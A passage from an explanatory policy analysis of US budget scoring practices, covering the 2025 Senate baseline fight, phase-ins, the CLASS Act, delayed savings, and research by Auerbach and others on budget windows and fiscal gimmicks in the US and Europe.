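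Whether the bill complied with Senate rules depended on the choice of baseline. Measured against current law, the Finance Committee's title cost $3.6 trillion, more than double its $1.5 trillion limit, and increased deficits after the budget window. The June draft of the same title reduced deficits during the window when measured against the Senate's baseline, and CBO found that the whole bill would not increase them afterward under that baseline. Republicans could therefore make the income tax cuts permanent without offsetting their cost and still pass the bill by a simple majority.

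### The votes on the baseline

Senate Republicans first planned to argue for the new baseline before the parliamentarian. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, thought they dropped that plan probably because they feared a negative ruling. Democrats asked for a joint meeting with her, but according to Deseret News (2025), Republicans refused, saying section 312 had already settled the matter. Graham told senators that the parliamentarian had said the baseline was up to the Budget chairman. Her advice is private, so outsiders cannot easily check his account.

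On June 29 the Republican majority leader, John Thune, raised a point of order against his own party's bill under the Byrd rule's test for deficits after the window. The Washington Examiner's *Senate spars over Trump agenda budget tactic as Democrats cry 'hypocrisy'* (2025) explains that he wanted a ruling against his objection, because it would establish Graham's power to set the baseline. The presiding officer ruled that the bill passed the test. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, appealed, and on June 30 the Senate upheld the ruling by 53 votes to 47, as the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Monday, June 30th, 2025* (2025) records.

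Another ruling went further. Senator Bill Hagerty, who was presiding, said he would sustain no budgetary point of order against the bill unless Graham agreed that there was a violation. The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies with budget* reports that Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, appealed. He cited a letter in which CBO's director said the Finance Committee's part of the bill would add $3.5 trillion to deficits by 2034 and more after that. His appeal also failed, 53 to 47.

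Republicans had the votes to win both appeals, but they may not have needed a majority. According to CRS, overturning the presiding officer on the Byrd rule takes 60 votes, so a ruling in their favor could have survived several defections. That threshold usually protects the rule from a narrow majority, but here it protected a ruling that made the rule much easier to satisfy. The bill passed the Senate on July 1 by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and President Donald Trump signed it on July 4.

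The Senate's 2025 approach is less clearly gaming than the 2017 sunset was. The Senate dropped the end date from the tax cuts and changed the baseline used to score them, which is closer to the exemptions that Congress openly grants from the PAYGO scorecards. But an exemption leaves the official cost estimate unchanged, while the Senate's baseline produced a new official estimate that supporters could quote, a deficit reduction of $366 billion.

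### Is the current-law baseline fair to tax cuts?

The law on baselines does treat taxes and spending differently. Section 907 of title 2 of the U.S. Code starts from a general rule that laws on mandatory spending and on receipts "operate in the manner specified in those laws". It then makes exceptions:

- If Congress created a spending program by a law enacted on or before August 5, 1997, and the program costs more than $50 million in the current year, the baseline assumes that it continues.
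- For newer programs above that amount, the treatment depends on how the Budget Committees or the White House budget office score them.
- If the law governing a program above that amount expires, the baseline assumes that the program continues on the same terms.
- Excise taxes that pay into a trust fund, such as the federal gasoline tax, continue at their current rates.

Under a separate rule, the baseline assumes that Congress will renew annual appropriations with an increase for inflation. No exception covers income taxes.

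Supporters of the 2025 baseline could point to large sums on the spending side. *Senators Marshall Introduces Legislation to Bring Accuracy to CBO Budget Baselines*, a 2026 press release from Senator Roger Marshall's office, says that CBO's projections include $1.8 trillion of mandatory spending on programs that expire under current law. Congress can renew those programs at no apparent cost. But a senator who wanted to renew an income tax cut had to find an offset or accept another expiry date, so the official process made it harder to keep temporary tax cuts than many temporary programs.

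They also argued that expiry was never realistic. In the *Congressional Record* (2025) for June 30, Thune described the bill as an extension of current tax policy that would prevent a tax increase of more than $4 trillion, $2.6 trillion of which would fall on families making less than $400,000 a year. Few politicians in either party wanted that to happen. A baseline in which most of the cuts continued was a better forecast than one in which they all ended.

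The record of other temporary laws is more mixed. Congress let the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts for top earners lapse, along with the larger child tax credit of 2021. The larger health insurance subsidies that began in 2021 ended after 2025, when the 2017 tax cuts were also scheduled to expire. The Senate's baseline extended 26 provisions of the 2017 law but not those subsidies. If the chair had counted every expiring policy as permanent, the baseline would have included them. Counting only the policies that Congress was likely to renew would have required some method for identifying them. Before the vote, Brookings similarly objected that the choice of what to include is subjective.

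The critics' best argument doesn't depend on forecasting. Republicans had used a sunset to pass the 2017 cuts at a lower official cost, then set the sunset aside when they wanted to extend the cuts for free. Suppose Congress enacts a tax cut worth $100 billion a year for five years and makes it permanent just before it expires. Each score covers ten years:

| Baseline used | First score | Score of the extension |
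|---|---|---|
| Current law both times | $500 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Current policy both times | $1,000 billion | $0 |
| Current law first, then current policy | $500 billion | $0 |

If scorekeepers use current law both times, every year's cost appears in one of the two scores. If they use current policy both times, they treat the cut as permanent from the start, so the full ten years' cost counts against the first Congress. If they use current law for the first score and current policy for the second, neither score includes the cost of any year after the fifth. The 2017 cuts followed this pattern.

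This also answers part of the complaint about spending. A baseline that carries a program forward is harmless if the program's first score counted the later years, and for programs created since 1997, the statute ties the baseline to how official scorers treat them. New spending also doesn't always get the favorable treatment, since CBO scored the Build Back Better programs as ending on the dates in the bill. But older programs stay in the baseline whether or not anyone counted their full cost, so the supporters' complaint is still fair for those programs.

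### The argument over precedent

Thune and Graham said that Democrats had done the same thing before. Thune cited Obama's use of a current-policy baseline in 2012 and traced the idea to Senator Edmund Muskie's budgets in 1977. Graham cited a 2008 farm bill, for which the Democratic budget chair, Kent Conrad, had changed the baseline. A 2022 staff report issued under another Democratic-caucus chair, Bernie Sanders, also supported the claim of authority, saying that the Budget chair "makes the call on questions of numbers".

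These examples show that the chair had discretion and that both parties found current-policy figures useful. They are weaker as precedents for the 2025 bill. Obama used his baseline to present his budgets and the 2013 law, but the official score of that law was still $4 trillion. Muskie's budgets came before the current baseline law and the Byrd rule, both from 1985. The farm bill was not a reconciliation bill.

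The closest match to the 2025 change is the treatment of the Head Start preschool program in the Build Back Better bill. In their budget resolution, Democrats instructed CBO to treat Head Start's funding as continuing, so that children leaving the program would not add to the cost of the new preschool plan. Roll Call reports that this lowered the bill's cost by about $19 billion. The 2025 change removed roughly 200 times as much. It also took effect, whereas the House passed the preschool plan but the Senate never voted on it.

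Some Republicans had doubts as well. Senator Bill Cassidy voted for the budget resolution but compared using the new baseline to opening Pandora's box. The House Budget chair, Jodey Arrington, said the Senate's plan set a dangerous precedent. Driessen shares their worry about what policymakers will do next with baselines they choose themselves. He blames the Bush and Obama administrations for making the method familiar, and the second Trump administration for accepting its use in the 2025 law.

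### New end dates in the 2025 law

The 2025 law made most of the old temporary tax cuts permanent and created some new temporary ones. Through 2028, workers can deduct some of their tips and overtime pay, car buyers can deduct interest on certain loans, and people aged 65 and over get an extra deduction. The American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO's Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) lists costs of $89.6 billion for the overtime deduction, $31.7 billion for tips and $30.6 billion for car loans. Together these three cost about $152 billion over four tax years, or $38 billion a year. At that rate, they would cost about $380 billion over ten years.

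The Senate's own limits do not explain these dates, even though the dates look like the sunsets of 2003. In the June draft, the Finance Committee's title reduced deficits by $295 billion against the Senate's baseline, although its instructions allowed an increase of $1.5 trillion. In 2034 alone, it reduced them by $179 billion. The committee could have made all three deductions permanent and still had ample room under its limit, and probably under the Byrd rule too.

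The end dates more likely came from the House. Its version had the same dates, and its tax committee worked under a limit measured against current law, so each added year of the deductions counted toward the limit. Some Republicans were also worried about the current-law cost, which newspapers continued to report. The timing also made political sense, since Trump had promised the deductions in his campaign and they would last until three weeks before the end of his term. Without better evidence of why the dates were chosen, this case is weaker than the 2017 one.

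Congress will have to decide in 2028 whether to extend the deductions. An extension would be scored at its full cost under CBO's ordinary baseline, but a Budget Committee chair who followed the 2025 example could make it appear free.

### The baseline in 2026

The budget resolutions of 2026 did not reopen the dispute over the 2017 tax cuts. The first, S. Con. Res. 33, covered fiscal years 2026 to 2035. The *Congressional Record*'s index entry *Budget—U.S.* shows that it led to a reconciliation bill that funded border security and immigration enforcement, and that the Senate debated the bill in early June and the House took it up on June 9.

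Later in the year, both chambers' Budget Committees produced resolutions for fiscal 2027. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *What's in the Senate's FY 2027 Budget Resolution?* reports that the Senate version would allow reconciliation bills to add up to $150 billion to deficits over ten years, and the House version up to $95 billion. Both resolutions take their revenue totals from CBO's February 2026 baseline. The Senate no longer needs a special baseline for the 2017 tax cuts, because they are now permanent law and CBO's ordinary projections include them.

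As a result, if a future Congress repeals some of the 2025 law's tax cuts, CBO will score the repeal as a saving that Congress can use to pay for something else. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *"First 100 Days" Agenda Could Cost More Than $4 Trillion* (November 19, 2026) estimates that repealing the law's tax cuts for high earners would raise about $2 trillion through 2037. It suggests this as one way for House Democrats to pay for about half of their plans for the next Congress. Those plans include $405 billion to restore the lapsed health insurance subsidies, which score at full cost because they are no longer in the baseline.

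Some Republicans proposed changing the baseline law itself. On April 22, 2026, Marshall introduced the *No Bias in the Baseline Act* (2026), which would delete the exceptions for expiring programs and trust-fund taxes and stop CBO from adding inflation to annual appropriations. A House bill with the same title (2026) followed a week later. On the same day, Representative Ben Cline introduced the *Cost Estimate Clarity Act* (2026), which would keep the current assumptions but require CBO to show their effects in its estimates.

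Supporters of the 2025 baseline complained that expiring programs were assumed to continue while expiring tax cuts were assumed to end. The Senate removed that difference by assuming that the tax cuts would continue too, whereas Marshall's bill would remove it by assuming that the programs would end. Renewing a large program such as food assistance would then count as new spending. This would make the baseline more consistent, but a worse forecast for programs that Congress nearly always renews. The bill would not amend section 312, the provision Graham relied on, so a future Budget chair could still claim the power to measure a bill against a different baseline.

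## Costs that arrive late and savings that are promised for later

A sunset takes a policy's later years out of the score. Drafters can get a similar result with a permanent policy if most of its cost comes late. They may phase in a tax cut slowly, so the budget window contains few years at full cost. They may pair a growing cost with offsets that grow more slowly, so the gap widens after year ten. Or they may spend money now and schedule the savings for the last years of the window, so the total balances only if later Congresses keep the savings in place.

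### Slow phase-ins and the 2001 estate tax repeal

Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year at full size. If it starts at once, it scores at $1 trillion over ten years. If Congress phases it in by equal tenths, the score is:

$10 billion + $20 billion + … + $100 billion = $550 billion

The phase-in saves $450 billion during the decade, but from year ten on, both versions cost $100 billion a year.

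The repeal of the estate tax was among the slowest of the phased-in cuts in the 2001 tax law. The top rate fell to 50 percent in 2002 and then by a percentage point a year to 45 percent in 2007. The exempt amount rose in steps to $3.5 million in 2009, and repeal did not take effect until 2010. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2001) estimated that the estate and gift tax provisions would cost $138 billion over ten years. About $54 billion of that came in fiscal 2011, the last year of the window, and no earlier year cost more than $24 billion.

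The cost in that last year comes from the single year of repeal before the law's sunset. Estate tax returns are due nine months after a death, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 8* explains, so the tax on most deaths in 2010 would have come due in fiscal 2011. At $54 billion a year, a full decade of repeal would have cost about $540 billion, nearly four times the score.

OMB Watch's *Analysis of What Happened to the Estate Tax in June 2001* (2001) attributes the delay in repealing the estate tax to the bill's $1.35 trillion limit. That limit explains the delay better than anything about the tax itself. President Bush's plan, which didn't have to fit the limit, would have cost about $1.8 trillion. The Congressional Research Service (2002) attributes part of the difference between his plan and the Senate's to his faster phase-in of rate cuts and estate tax repeal. CRFB found little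 tax justification for any of the law's phase-ins.

### Medicare doctors' pay

By 2015, Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) formula called for deep cuts in doctors' fees. Congress had repeatedly postponed the cuts with short-term laws known as "doc fixes" and, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), had offset the cost 98 percent of the time. That year Congress replaced the formula permanently and offset only a third of the new spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would add $141 billion to deficits through 2025. CRFB's *SGR Bill Would Add $500 Billion to Long-Term Debt* gives a rough estimate of the effect over two decades.

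The $500 billion includes about $150 billion of interest, which scores leave out. That is part of why the cost seems to more than triple between the two estimates. The table lists interest separately and shows the second decade's cost, calculated by subtraction.

| | Through 2025 | Second decade | Both decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spending | $210 billion | $390 billion | $600 billion |
| Offsets | $70 billion | $180 billion | $250 billion |
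| Net cost before interest | about $140 billion | $210 billion | $350 billion |
| Interest | not counted | | $150 billion |

Before interest, the bill costs about one and a half times as much in the second decade as in the first. The offsets grow by a larger percentage than the spending, though by fewer dollars. That comparison is uncertain because the group said it was more confident of the net cost than of the separate parts. Still, these figures don't show costs soaring after the first decade.

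The bill's supporters preferred to compare it with freezing doctors' pay. House Speaker John Boehner announced that CBO had confirmed savings for taxpayers, as The Daily Signal's *CBO* (2015) reports. Compared with a freeze, the middle of CBO's range of outcomes for the second decade was a small net saving, but CBO expected higher costs than under current law. The comparison with a freeze assumes that future Congresses would have borrowed to pay for every doc fix, although past ones had nearly always found offsets.

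A 2014 House bill is a better example of gaming. It would have replaced the same formula at a ten-year cost of $138 billion and delayed the individual insurance mandate for five years, which was scored as saving $159 billion. The bill therefore appeared to reduce deficits, but CRFB notes that it had a large net cost in the second half of the window, when the temporary saving had ended and the higher fees continued. The 2015 law scored much worse because its sponsors left most of its cost, $141 billion, without an offset. That may have been poor budgeting, but the cost was visible in the score.

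### The CLASS Act

The 2010 Affordable Care Act created the Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS) program, a voluntary federal insurance plan for long-term care. Workers would pay monthly premiums for at least five years. After that, members who could no longer manage everyday tasks such as dressing or bathing could collect an average of at least $50 a day.

Because nobody could collect benefits in the first five years, the program started with income and almost no costs. The Congressional Budget Office (2009) estimated that the Senate's version would take in $88 billion in premiums through 2019 and pay $14 billion in benefits. After smaller items, the program would reduce deficits by $72 billion, close to the $70 billion that CRFB gives for the law. The projected annual saving peaked at $11.2 billion in 2015 and fell to $6.8 billion by 2019. CBO expected the program to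 save less in the 2020s and then to increase deficits by tens of billions of dollars in each later decade.

An early version capped the average premium at $65 a month. When CBO questioned the program's long-run finances, Senator Judd Gregg, a Republican, won an amendment requiring yearly premium changes to keep it solvent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *CBO Eyes LTC Proposal* (2009). The final law required solvency over 75 years and barred the use of taxpayer money for benefits. By November 2009, CBO expected an average premium of $123 and had raised its estimate of the ten-year saving from $58 billion to $72 billion. Higher premiums strengthen an insurance fund and also bring in more cash early, so Gregg's safeguard probably made the program a larger offset too.

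It may seem odd that a solvent program would add to deficits, but the reason is interest. Suppose a member pays $1,000 and the fund lends it to the Treasury at 4 percent for 25 years:

$1,000 × 1.04²⁵ ≈ $2,666

The fund can then pay a benefit of $2,666. But its interest comes from another part of the government, so the budget as a whole records $1,000 coming in and $2,666 going out. If the government uses the $1,000 to borrow less, it still breaks even, because it avoids paying $1,666 of interest to outside lenders. If Congress spends the $1,000 on something else, the government loses that saving and must find the whole $2,666 later. Marron (2009) argued in *CLASS Act Fails the Offset Test* that long-term insurance should produce early surpluses, but that Congress shouldn't count them as an offset.

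Actuaries worried instead that the program would attract the people most likely to need care, because it had to accept every eligible worker, including those in poor health. Their claims would raise premiums, which would drive away healthier members and raise premiums again. Insurers call this adverse selection. The American Academy of Actuaries (2009) warned in July 2009 that it might make the program unsustainable. In November, Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, wrote of "a significant risk of failure", as ThinkAdvisor's *CMS Actuary CLASS Act Would Not Work* (2009) reports. He expected the House version to bring in $39 billion in its first nine years and to become a net cost by 2025. CBO's estimate was $102 billion through 2019.

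After the law passed, the Department of Health and Human Services spent 19 months looking for a workable plan. Greenlee (2011), the program's administrator, reported in *Memorandum on the CLASS Program* that the most natural plan under the statute would cost members between $235 and $391 a month, and perhaps $3,000 a month if adverse selection was severe. The department could design sounder plans, for example by requiring members to earn at least $12,000 a year instead of $1,120, but the statute might not allow those changes. On October 14, 2011, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, suspended the program.

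Until then, the score had protected CLASS from repeal. CBO's March 2011 baseline included $81 billion of net receipts from the program over ten years, so a repeal bill would have appeared to increase deficits. Reason's *Did the CBO Just Clear the Way For the Repeal of ObamaCare's* describes legislators who thought the program unworkable but didn't want to cast that vote. Three days after the suspension, CBO's *The CLASS Long-Term Care Insurance Program* (2011) announced that the agency would now score repeal as having no budgetary impact. Congress repealed the program in January 2013, in the same law that made most of the Bush tax cuts permanent. CLASS never collected a premium, but its $70 billion had counted toward the health law's savings in 2010, and no later bill had to make up the loss.

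The program was probably not designed to game the score. The five-year wait keeps benefits out of the early budget, but it also discourages people from joining only when they are about to need care. Private insurers, too, collect premiums for years before they pay most claims. Even a 30-year window might have shown a net saving, because the program was projected to save $72 billion in the first decade, save less in the second and cost tens of billions in the third.

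Using the premiums to pay for the rest of the health law is harder to defend, because the program would owe that money to its members. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Eight Gimmicks to Look Out For This Budget Season* accepts some timing shifts as legitimate, but calls a shift a likely gimmick if it lacks a policy justification or uses temporary savings to offset permanent costs. CLASS had a policy justification, but its temporary savings were used to offset permanent costs. The program's collapse was a separate matter, since adverse selection would have threatened it under any budget window.

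### Savings that a later Congress can cancel

Delaying a spending cut or a tax increase makes the ten-year score worse, because fewer years of savings or revenue fall inside the window. Drafters accept the worse score because a dollar saved in year ten still fully offsets a dollar spent in year one. They can offer voters the benefits now and leave the unpopular cuts or tax increases to a later Congress.

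The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 eased near-term spending limits and offset the cost with $85 billion of savings. CRFB found that $47 billion of these savings came in the last two years of the window, compared with $17 billion if Congress had spread them evenly. Congress later repealed one of the late offsets, a change to military retirement benefits, and replaced it with an extension of automatic spending cuts that would take effect even later. Even when the savings arrive, the delay adds interest costs. In CRFB's example, a law that adds $100 billion to the deficit in 2018 and subtracts $100 billion in 2027 costs another $28 billion in interest, which the score doesn't include.

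A late start makes a saving easier to cancel, though some late savings do take effect. The Affordable Care Act relied partly on a tax on high-cost employer health plans, often called the Cadillac tax, which was due to begin in 2018, the ninth year of the window. Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in December 2019, before any employer had paid it. Unlike CLASS, the tax was workable as written, but employers and unions both opposed it and had years to campaign. The same law's largest Medicare cut slowed the growth of payments to hospitals and other providers. It was phased in gradually and did take effect.

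The 2025 tax law also delayed its spending cuts. Boehm (2025), in *Senate's Tax Bill Will Add $270 Billion to the Deficit Next Year*, reported that the Senate's bill contained about $1.3 trillion of spending reductions, almost all in the last five years of the window. Much of the bill's cost began at once with the extension of the 2017 tax cuts. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic, pointed out that the bill would add $270 billion to the next year's deficit even under the Senate's own baseline. The delay let Congress claim the spending cuts as offsets for current tax cuts while later lawmakers still had time to cancel the spending cuts. It can't have improved the ten-year total, since earlier cuts would have saved more.

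### Time to adjust

Supporters of gradual change usually argue that households, firms and governments need time to adjust. Employers negotiate health benefits in multiyear contracts. Hospitals must plan staffing before their payments fall, and states need new systems before they can enforce new benefit rules. A sudden cut could cause hardship that a few years' notice would prevent.

This defense works better for tax increases and spending cuts than for tax cuts. A family needs some notice of a lost benefit, but hardly needs nine years to prepare for a lower estate tax. New spending programs fall in between, because agencies need time to set them up. Delaying a tax cut improves its score, while delaying savings makes the score worse, so the defense is weaker where delay helps the score. Even for savings, the length of the delay needs a reason, and eight years was longer than most employers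 would have needed to redesign a health plan.

A longer budget window would count more of the cost of a slow phase-in. But it could make promised savings less reliable, because a 20-year window would let drafters offset a tax cut today with spending cuts promised for year 19.

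## How long the window should be, and what the data show about gaming

Auerbach studied the trade-off between longer and shorter windows in *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control* (circulated in 2004, published in a journal in 2006). He argued that there may be an optimal window, and that a well-designed one would remove the incentive to use sunsets to avoid budget limits. In 2008 he found signs that Congress had changed the timing of its laws when the measure changed.

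### Why short and long windows both fail

Auerbach's argument concerns governments that would like to pass costs on to later taxpayers, and budget rules that are supposed to protect those taxpayers. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, use a separate model that expresses a similar bias as a single number, β, between 0 and 1. When their government decides how much to spend, it judges the result roughly as follows:

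Value = benefit of spending now + β × discounted benefit of all later spending

Before it has to decide, the same government would set β at 1, so it has a reason to adopt a rule that restrains its later choices. One interpretation of β is the probability that today's policymakers will still be in government later. If that probability is 60 percent, they give later spending only 60 percent of the weight they would give it if they were sure to stay.

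A limit tight enough to prevent overspending will also sometimes block worthwhile borrowing, because in this model the government learns things about its spending needs that the rule-makers can't verify. Bergmann and Moretti, in *Trading budget deficits for public investment*, add that a cap on deficits also makes a biased government invest too little. In their 2026 model, having no rule is better than requiring a balanced budget if the bias is moderate, but worse if it is large.

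A window that is too short misses costs that fall after its end, as the moved payments did. Making it too long allows credit for offsets far in the future. Suppose Congress uses a 30-year window and pays for a tax cut today with a tax increase in year 29. Later legislatures would have decades to cancel the increase. Auerbach objects to giving credit for it even if it takes effect, because the people who pay it are the future taxpayers the rule was supposed to protect. Better enforcement of promises would solve only the problem of cancellation.

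Longer windows are also harder to forecast. In *Why We Should Stick With A 10-Year Budget Window*, McClelland drew on his years at CBO to oppose a 20-year window. CBO's 90 percent confidence range for the deficit five years ahead was plus or minus 5 percent of GDP. By his rough extension, the range 20 years ahead would be plus or minus 17 percent. That total spread of 34 percent of GDP was larger than all federal spending, which was about 20 percent.

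Those figures describe the whole deficit, whereas a score measures one bill's effect on it. An unforeseen recession changes the deficit both with and without the bill, so much of the error cancels out. McClelland's point about growth rates applies more directly to scores. If a program's costs grow by 5.5 percent a year instead of 5 percent, they are about 5 percent higher than expected after ten years and 10 percent higher after 20. When two senators asked CBO for a 20-year estimate of a 2017 health bill's effect on Medicaid, the agency replaced its usual model with what it called "fairly mechanical projections of growth".

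A longer window can also loosen a budget rule. Some Republicans wanted 20-year scoring in 2017 because the Byrd rule prohibits deficit increases only after the window closes. McClelland pointed out that a 20-year window would let a reconciliation bill cut taxes without offsets for 20 years instead of ten.

### Counting later years for less

Auerbach suggested in 2008 that Congress might have had better results from a multi-year window that discounted later years. In general form, such a score would be:

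Weighted score = w₁(D₁ − B₁) + w₂(D₂ − B₂) + … + w₁₀(D₁₀ − B₁₀)

As before, D is the deficit with the bill and B is the baseline deficit. The weights w₁ to w₁₀ are all 1 in an ordinary score. To see how declining weights affect a sunset, suppose each year counts for a fixed fraction d of the year before, so that year one has a weight of 1, year two a weight of d, and year three a weight of d². Congress sets a limit on the weighted score, and drafters choose between a tax cut that lasts ten years and one that expires after five. The five-year version can be larger each year by this factor:

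(1 + d + … + d⁹) ÷ (1 + d + … + d⁴) = 1 + d⁵

With equal weights, d is 1 and the factor is 2. The sunset then lets drafters double the annual tax cut, as the $350 billion limit encouraged them to do in 2003. If each year counts for half as much as the year before, the factor is only 1.03. Drafters who want a permanent tax cut could then make the annual cut only 3 percent larger by adding a sunset, and they would risk losing the whole cut in year six, so most would probably leave the sunset out.

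The table applies four illustrative sets of weights to three of the techniques already described. The phase-in is a tax cut that grows by a tenth of its full size each year for ten years.

| Weight of each year relative to the year before | Extra annual tax cut from a five-year sunset | Phase-in's score as a share of the score for starting at full size | Credit for $1 saved in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
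| 1.0 (ordinary score) | 100% | 55% | $1.00 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 46% | $0.39 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 38% | $0.13 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 20% | less than $0.01 |

Steeper weights reduce the reward for sunsets and for promises of late savings, but increase the reward for slow phase-ins. The 2001 repeal of the estate tax would have looked even cheaper, because its high cost in the tenth year would have counted for little in 2001. Once the repeal was law, no later bill would have had to account for that cost.

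Auerbach says that the best weights depend partly on how stable the government is and how politically difficult it is to change existing policies. A low weight on year ten makes more sense for a spending cut that Congress will probably cancel than for a tax cut that voters will defend once they have it. A single set of weights would therefore be wrong for some provisions, but separate weights would require scorekeepers to predict what later Congresses will do, and CBO declines to make such predictions.

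Removing the incentive for sunsets would still make the remaining ones easier to interpret. Auerbach recalls in *Red sails in the sunset* that Congress used to put end dates mainly on small tax provisions it wanted to review, such as the credits for research and low-income housing. He argues in the 2004 paper that temporary provisions could be taken at face value under suitable weights. The Byrd rule would also have to change, because it checks the years after the window separately and would still give drafters of unfunded tax cuts a reason to add an end date.

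### The one-year targets of 1985 to 1990

Economists have disagreed about whether budget rules matter at all. Poterba (1996), in *Do Budget Rules Work?*, contrasts the view that governments get around rules by changing their accounting or the nominal timing of taxes and spending with the view that rules do constrain politicians.

Congress can repeal its own rules by majority vote, but Auerbach gives a reason they might still bind it. Suppose every legislator prefers a low deficit but also wants money for a favorite program. Without a rule, a legislator who holds back loses the program and hardly changes the deficit, so everyone asks for more. Under a rule that sets an overall limit, more money for one program means less for another, and the requests may cancel out. A majority could then prefer the results with the rule.

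The most useful evidence comes from a change in what Congress measured. In late 1985 it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a deficit target for each year and required a balanced budget in fiscal 1991. If Congress was on course to miss a target, automatic spending cuts would make up the difference. The Supreme Court found the first version unconstitutional, and in 1987 Congress passed a new one that also postponed the balanced budget to 1993. Only the coming year's deficit counted toward the target, so savings that arrived a year later did not help meet it.

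Robert Reischauer, then CBO's director, estimated in 1990 that one-time savings, which include asset sales, made up half of the deficit reduction in these years. His figure probably overstates gaming because he identified the savings by type, and a government can have good reasons to sell an asset. The figure is also incomplete because some changes in timing, as Auerbach notes, are too subtle to identify individually.

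Auerbach looked instead at the timing of all legislated changes. CBO revises its budget projections about twice a year and separates the effects of new laws from those of the economy and other factors. He used these revisions to build a series beginning in 1984. For each period, he added up how much new laws were expected to reduce the deficit in the year of enactment and in each of the next four years, relative to the size of the economy.

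A permanent tax increase normally raises more money each year as the economy grows, so deficit reduction should rise over the five years. Auerbach found this pattern both before the annual targets and after 1990, when Congress replaced them with rules that covered several years. In both periods, new laws increased the deficit in the year of enactment and reduced it later. Under the annual targets, much more of the reduction came in the first year.

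This comparison comes close to the practical test for gaming, which is whether drafters would have chosen the same design under a different measure. It covers Congress as a whole, so it can't show which laws were gamed. Early savings can also be real. Congress might have met an annual target by starting a permanent spending cut sooner, which would shift the pattern toward the first year without any loss later.

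The evidence of gaming is stronger for the annual targets than for the multi-year rules that followed. Before 1985, Congress made multi-year projections but had no binding limit on deficits, and deficit reduction already came late in the projection period. The late savings of the 1990s may therefore have been a return to normal practice rather than an effect of the new window. Auerbach has only three observations for the earlier period, so this comparison is weak.

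Auerbach also estimated how tax and spending laws responded to the economy. Under the annual targets, his estimates point toward tax increases and spending cuts when output fell short of its potential, which would tend to deepen a recession. One would expect this, because the targets made no allowance for a weak economy. But he had only nine observations for the period, and none of the estimates was statistically significant.

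The table shows how much new laws reduced the deficit in an average half-year, as a share of what the economy could produce at normal capacity. Auerbach combined the effects over five years and gave each year half the weight of the one before, because those weights fitted the data best. The adjusted column estimates what Congress would have done in each period under the same average budget and economic conditions.

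| Period | Actual deficit reduction | Adjusted for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Annual targets, 1986–1990 | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| Multi-year rules, 1991–1999 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| After the rules lost force, 1999–2007 | −0.33% | −0.07% |

Adjusting for conditions removes more than three-quarters of the deficit increase in the last row. Large surpluses were expected around 2000, and Congress tends to cut taxes and spend more when it expects surpluses. Without the adjustment, Congress would appear to have become far less careful once the rules lost force.

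Auerbach calls any conclusion that the rules reduced deficits "highly tentative". The 1990s had years of divided government and no new recession, and Bill Clinton was president for most of the decade. When Auerbach tried to separate the effect of Clinton's presidency from that of the 1990 rules, neither set of estimates was significant. He is more confident that the rules changed the pattern of legislation than that they changed its total effect on deficits, and the pattern is more useful for studying gaming.

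Later data cast doubt on any simple link between a long window and fiscal restraint. Auerbach and Yagan (2024) found that Congress responded to projected deficits from 1984 to 2003 but not from 2004 to 2024. Congress already used a ten-year window before 2004 and kept it afterward, so the window's length does not explain the change.

### Two ways of finding gaming in Europe

Governments in the European Union also faced a one-year measure, the annual deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP. If a government changes only the reported deficit, its debt can still reveal the difference:

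Change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

The stock-flow adjustment is the part of the change in debt that the deficit doesn't explain. Suppose a government borrows €1 billion and gives it to a failing state railway. If its accountants record the money as a subsidy, the deficit rises by €1 billion. If they record it as a purchase of shares, the debt still rises by €1 billion but the deficit doesn't change, so the €1 billion appears in the stock-flow adjustment.

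In their 2006 paper *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debt?*, the economists Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff used this identity to look for creative accounting in EU countries. They found that governments had used stock-flow adjustments to hide deficits under the EU's fiscal rules. Governments did this especially with the part of the deficit caused by economic downturns, when cutting spending or raising taxes is hardest.

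A large adjustment in one country proves little about gaming, because it may have an innocent cause. A government may buy shares that are worth their price, or a fall in its currency may raise the value of its foreign-currency debt. Von Hagen and Wolff therefore relied on a pattern across countries and years, since innocent adjustments should not systematically replace reported deficits when a deficit limit applies.

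Their method can miss gaming that lowers debt and deficits together. If a government takes on future pension obligations in return for a lump sum, as France did with France Télécom, and uses the cash to borrow less, both figures improve. The pension obligations appear in neither, so the equation shows nothing unusual.

In *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe* (2005), Vincent Koen and Paul van den Noord of the OECD listed one-off measures and creative accounting that EU governments had used since the early 1990s. They found that governments were more likely to use them when the deficit rules were close to binding.

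A list of this kind can include pension deals that the debt equation misses. But whoever compiles it has to decide case by case what counts as a one-off or a gimmick, and can list only the measures they find. Von Hagen and Wolff avoided those decisions, but as a result could not say which transactions were suspect. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement that fiscal rules encouraged such accounting is better evidence than either study alone.

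### Fixed and rolling end dates

The 1990 rules replaced the one-year target with a longer horizon with a fixed end. Under the original PAYGO rule, new laws could not increase the deficit in any fiscal year through 1995. A law enacted in fiscal 1991 had to pass the test for five years, and one enacted in 1992 for four. By 1995 only one year would have been left, and the test would not have covered a tax cut that began in fiscal 1996.

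Congress never let the horizon get that short. In 1993 it extended the rule to 1998, again with a fixed end, and in 1997 it adopted a horizon that moved forward each year. The test covered three years just before the first extension and two years just before the second. Auerbach cites the shrinking horizon as one reason the PAYGO rules weakened Congress's responses to surpluses and recessions without eliminating them. He did not test whether drafters moved more costs past the end date as it approached, so the danger Reischauer described in 1993 is plausible but unmeasured here.

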